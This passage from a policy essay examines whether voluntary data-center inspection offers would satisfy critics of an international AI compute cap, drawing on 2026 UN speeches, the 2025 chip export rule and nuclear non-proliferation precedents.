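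The same demands dominated the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI was too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and Secretary-General António Guterres asked for greater access for the billions of people who have none. Two coalitions of campaigners, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, wanted more than access, and called for an approach to AI led by the Global South in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

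India, which hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, has stressed access and independence. In India's statement to the Security Council, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, George (2025) said countries should deploy AI so that everyone could share its benefits. A year later the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. A country that holds to that position would probably dislike any low cap on training, no matter how many American data centers inspectors had visited.

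These complaints reflect a real concentration of compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey of public cloud computing that found AI chips for rent in only 30 countries. Cloud providers group their data centers into regions, and the United States and China had 49 of the 101 regions with such chips. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, but the paper is not an official position.

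### What the chip rules added to the grievance

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that ranked countries in three tiers, as described in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Eighteen close allies and chip-making economies could buy AI chips freely, while China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The remaining countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, each got a quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, although companies that met strict American security requirements could exceed it.

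That quota is about a thirtieth of what Colossus 2, a single American site, held in late 2026. The rule set the frontier at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and CSIS thought it was meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind. On the earlier round figures, a country could still have reached $10^{26}$ FLOP in about two months, but only if it put its whole quota into one cluster.

CSIS predicted that ambitious middle-tier countries would resent the rule. It distinguished telling a country that it was never going to win from telling it "you are not allowed to try". An analyst's forecast is weaker evidence than a government's own protest. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the 2026 speeches suggest that the resentment did not depend on it.

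China used the issue at the Security Council in September, when its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and recommended open-source models instead. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative. China can therefore offer these governments open-source models and membership in the organisation, neither of which involves inspectors.

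### What would win them over

In these remarks, no one asks for inspectors in American or Chinese data centers, so an offer would probably do little to satisfy this group. The nuclear record supports this. India rejected the treaty in 1968 despite the American and British offers, and the non-aligned states still object to their rank nearly sixty years later.

A seat in the inspectorate would come closer to what they have asked for. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a two-member council because the United States and China are powerful and a small council can change the rules quickly, though the treaty allows for more members later. Dar told the Security Council that decisions on the risks of AI could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals", an objection that would also apply to a council of two.

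The nuclear precedent for sharing control of an inspectorate is only moderately encouraging. India has sat on the IAEA's Board since the agency's early years but has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The seat kept India involved in the agency's work but did not persuade it to accept a lower rank under the treaty.

Access to compute might matter more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite its 191 members as a reason to copy its structure. Gomes opposes restricting access without providing an alternative, and thinks subsidised, monitored cloud services would keep more AI work where auditors could see it. Gomes also proposes an international body with functions like the IAEA's. At least one critic of restrictions would therefore accept oversight if it came with access.

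The amount of compute needed to make access meaningful depends on the cap. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it set aside 1 per cent of them for 150 other countries, each would get

$$\frac{0.01 \times 14{,}000{,}000}{150} \approx 930 \text{ chips}.$$

Nearly a thousand chips can perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in about a month. Under a cap at that level, each country given that many chips could train the largest new model that anyone could legally make. Under a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP, the same chips would need more than 80 years to reach the limit, so the gift would barely help a country catch up. A strict cap therefore allows equality in training with fairly few chips, but the leaders would keep their existing models, and a country would need many more chips to serve a large population.

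Some governments would still refuse. Nigeria's vice president said "we refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued against giving governments power over AI innovation. Russia wants each state to decide on its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by China's state news agency (Shang and Tan, 2026). Changing how inspectors enforce the cap would not satisfy governments that object to the cap itself.

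### The two AI leaders

The United States and China would presumably each want proof that the other was obeying a cap. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. It proposes a pact that would not require trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

But that is a Harvard fellow's argument, and neither government, in its main public statements in autumn 2026, asked for a right to inspect the other's data centers. American officials spoke mostly against international control. Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". China is more open to international control, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), which says that Beijing does not oppose international oversight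 within the UN. That general position does not commit Beijing to admitting American inspectors to a data center in Inner Mongolia.

The United States and China have limited their talks to easier subjects. Before the Shenzhen summit, Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the September talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Bessent also said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". If that applies to inspections, the United States would be unlikely to open its data centers unless China did the same, though in 1967 it was willing to open its reactors alone.

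Even if the United States and China made matching offers, these would not prove compliance, because each state could leave its forbidden work off its list of sites open to inspection. Cold War experience supports this prediction. Two years after the Soviet Union's voluntary offer to the IAEA took effect, the United States still insisted on sending its own inspectors to Soviet missile bases. Nobody seriously suggested that IAEA visits to a few Soviet civil plants could replace those inspectors.

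The leaders would need a duty to declare every large site and a right to look for undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, relies on a single analysis showing that outsiders can detect a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It warns that this analysis does not establish how small a site they could find, and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. By the earlier round figures, a site of that size could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in three days but would need about eight years to reach $10^{27}$. If the cap were low, a rival therefore could not rely on finding a hidden site before it exceeded the cap. The survey also does not settle how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and it adds that worries about sovereignty may stop verification before technical limits do.

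Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, which would reduce worries about military secrecy because inspectors could check chips without entering a base. They rate this as highly feasible within one to two years. The United States and China would then have fewer legitimate reasons to keep a site off the list of those open to inspection, though their militaries might not want to move their AI work.

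### Safety advocates

People who support a cap because they fear catastrophe have set out their demands in the most detail. In late 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes treaty language for such a prohibition. Its inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The drafters accept that this could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up America's lead.

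These advocates would probably reject a voluntary offer as a way to enforce a cap. The obvious precedent is Iraq, which came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Some might even prefer no inspections to a few reassuring ones, because a clean report on five listed buildings could persuade politicians that the problem was under control. They would also want penalties. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest trade restrictions, revoked licences and chips that switch themselves off when they exceed a limit.

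People worried about AI who would rather begin with narrow agreements than with a treaty that strict, as Dario Amodei would, have more use for trial visits. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, told the Security Council in September that the three main threats from AI were catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A cap that two governments ran by themselves could reduce the threats of misuse and loss of control but make concentration of power worse.

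Safety advocates also have a practical reason to care about countries with few chips. The 2025 treaty proposal estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The proposal predicts that most countries will join once they understand the danger, and it would use security benefits, access to AI infrastructure, or sanctions to persuade the rest. The speeches at the UN suggest that this is optimistic. Pakistan already takes the danger seriously but still objects to letting a few governments decide what to do about it.

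### When the cap binds the leaders too

The nuclear offers eased an inequality that the treaty had created, but a compute cap need not create one. If the United States and China had to follow the same limit on new training runs as Brazil, the most important inequality would be gone, although they would keep their existing models and much larger stocks of chips. If the cap exempted them, the situation would be almost the same as in 1967.

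A third possibility is that the two leaders could bind themselves but handle enforcement themselves, an arrangement with no close equivalent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The table gives the likely effect of adding a voluntary offer in each case, and every entry is inference.

| Critics | Leaders exempt | Leaders bound, and they alone enforce | Leaders bound, and others share enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
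| States with AI industries | Eases the complaint about inspection, but rivals can still outbuild them | Gives them some independent evidence | Adds little, since inspection is compulsory |
| States that want a say and a share | Changes almost nothing | Helps slightly, but they still have no say | Adds little; access to compute becomes the main issue |
| The AI leaders | They have no limit of their own to verify | They rely on their own inspectors | They rely on their own and international inspectors |
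| Safety advocates | The largest developers remain free | Helps only as a check on the leaders | Adds little beyond early practice |

The leading countries can most easily offer inspections when they are exempt from the rules, because inspectors then cannot catch them in a violation. But that exemption would also give most critics their strongest grounds for complaint.

An offer could be useful in the middle case, where American and Chinese inspectors would watch each other closely but governments such as Brazil's or Nigeria's would have to take their word for what they found. If both leaders also let an international inspectorate choose some sites from a list, its staff could repeat the chip counts and publish whether they matched. President Clinton's 1993 offer gave outsiders a similar check on a nuclear power by letting the IAEA verify that surplus weapons material stayed out of warheads.

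It would also offer some protection against collusion. A rival's inspectors are good at catching one leader who cheats, but they are no help if both leaders quietly agree to ignore the cap. Visits to a few sites are bad at finding a single forbidden run and much better at finding widespread disregard for the rules. If forbidden training were under way at 20 of 40 listed sites, and international inspectors visited four chosen at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the 20 would be

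$$1 - \frac{20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17}{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37} \approx 95 \text{ per cent}.$$

Inspectors would still have to recognise what they saw. The two governments could also plan together to train AI models at sites that neither had listed.
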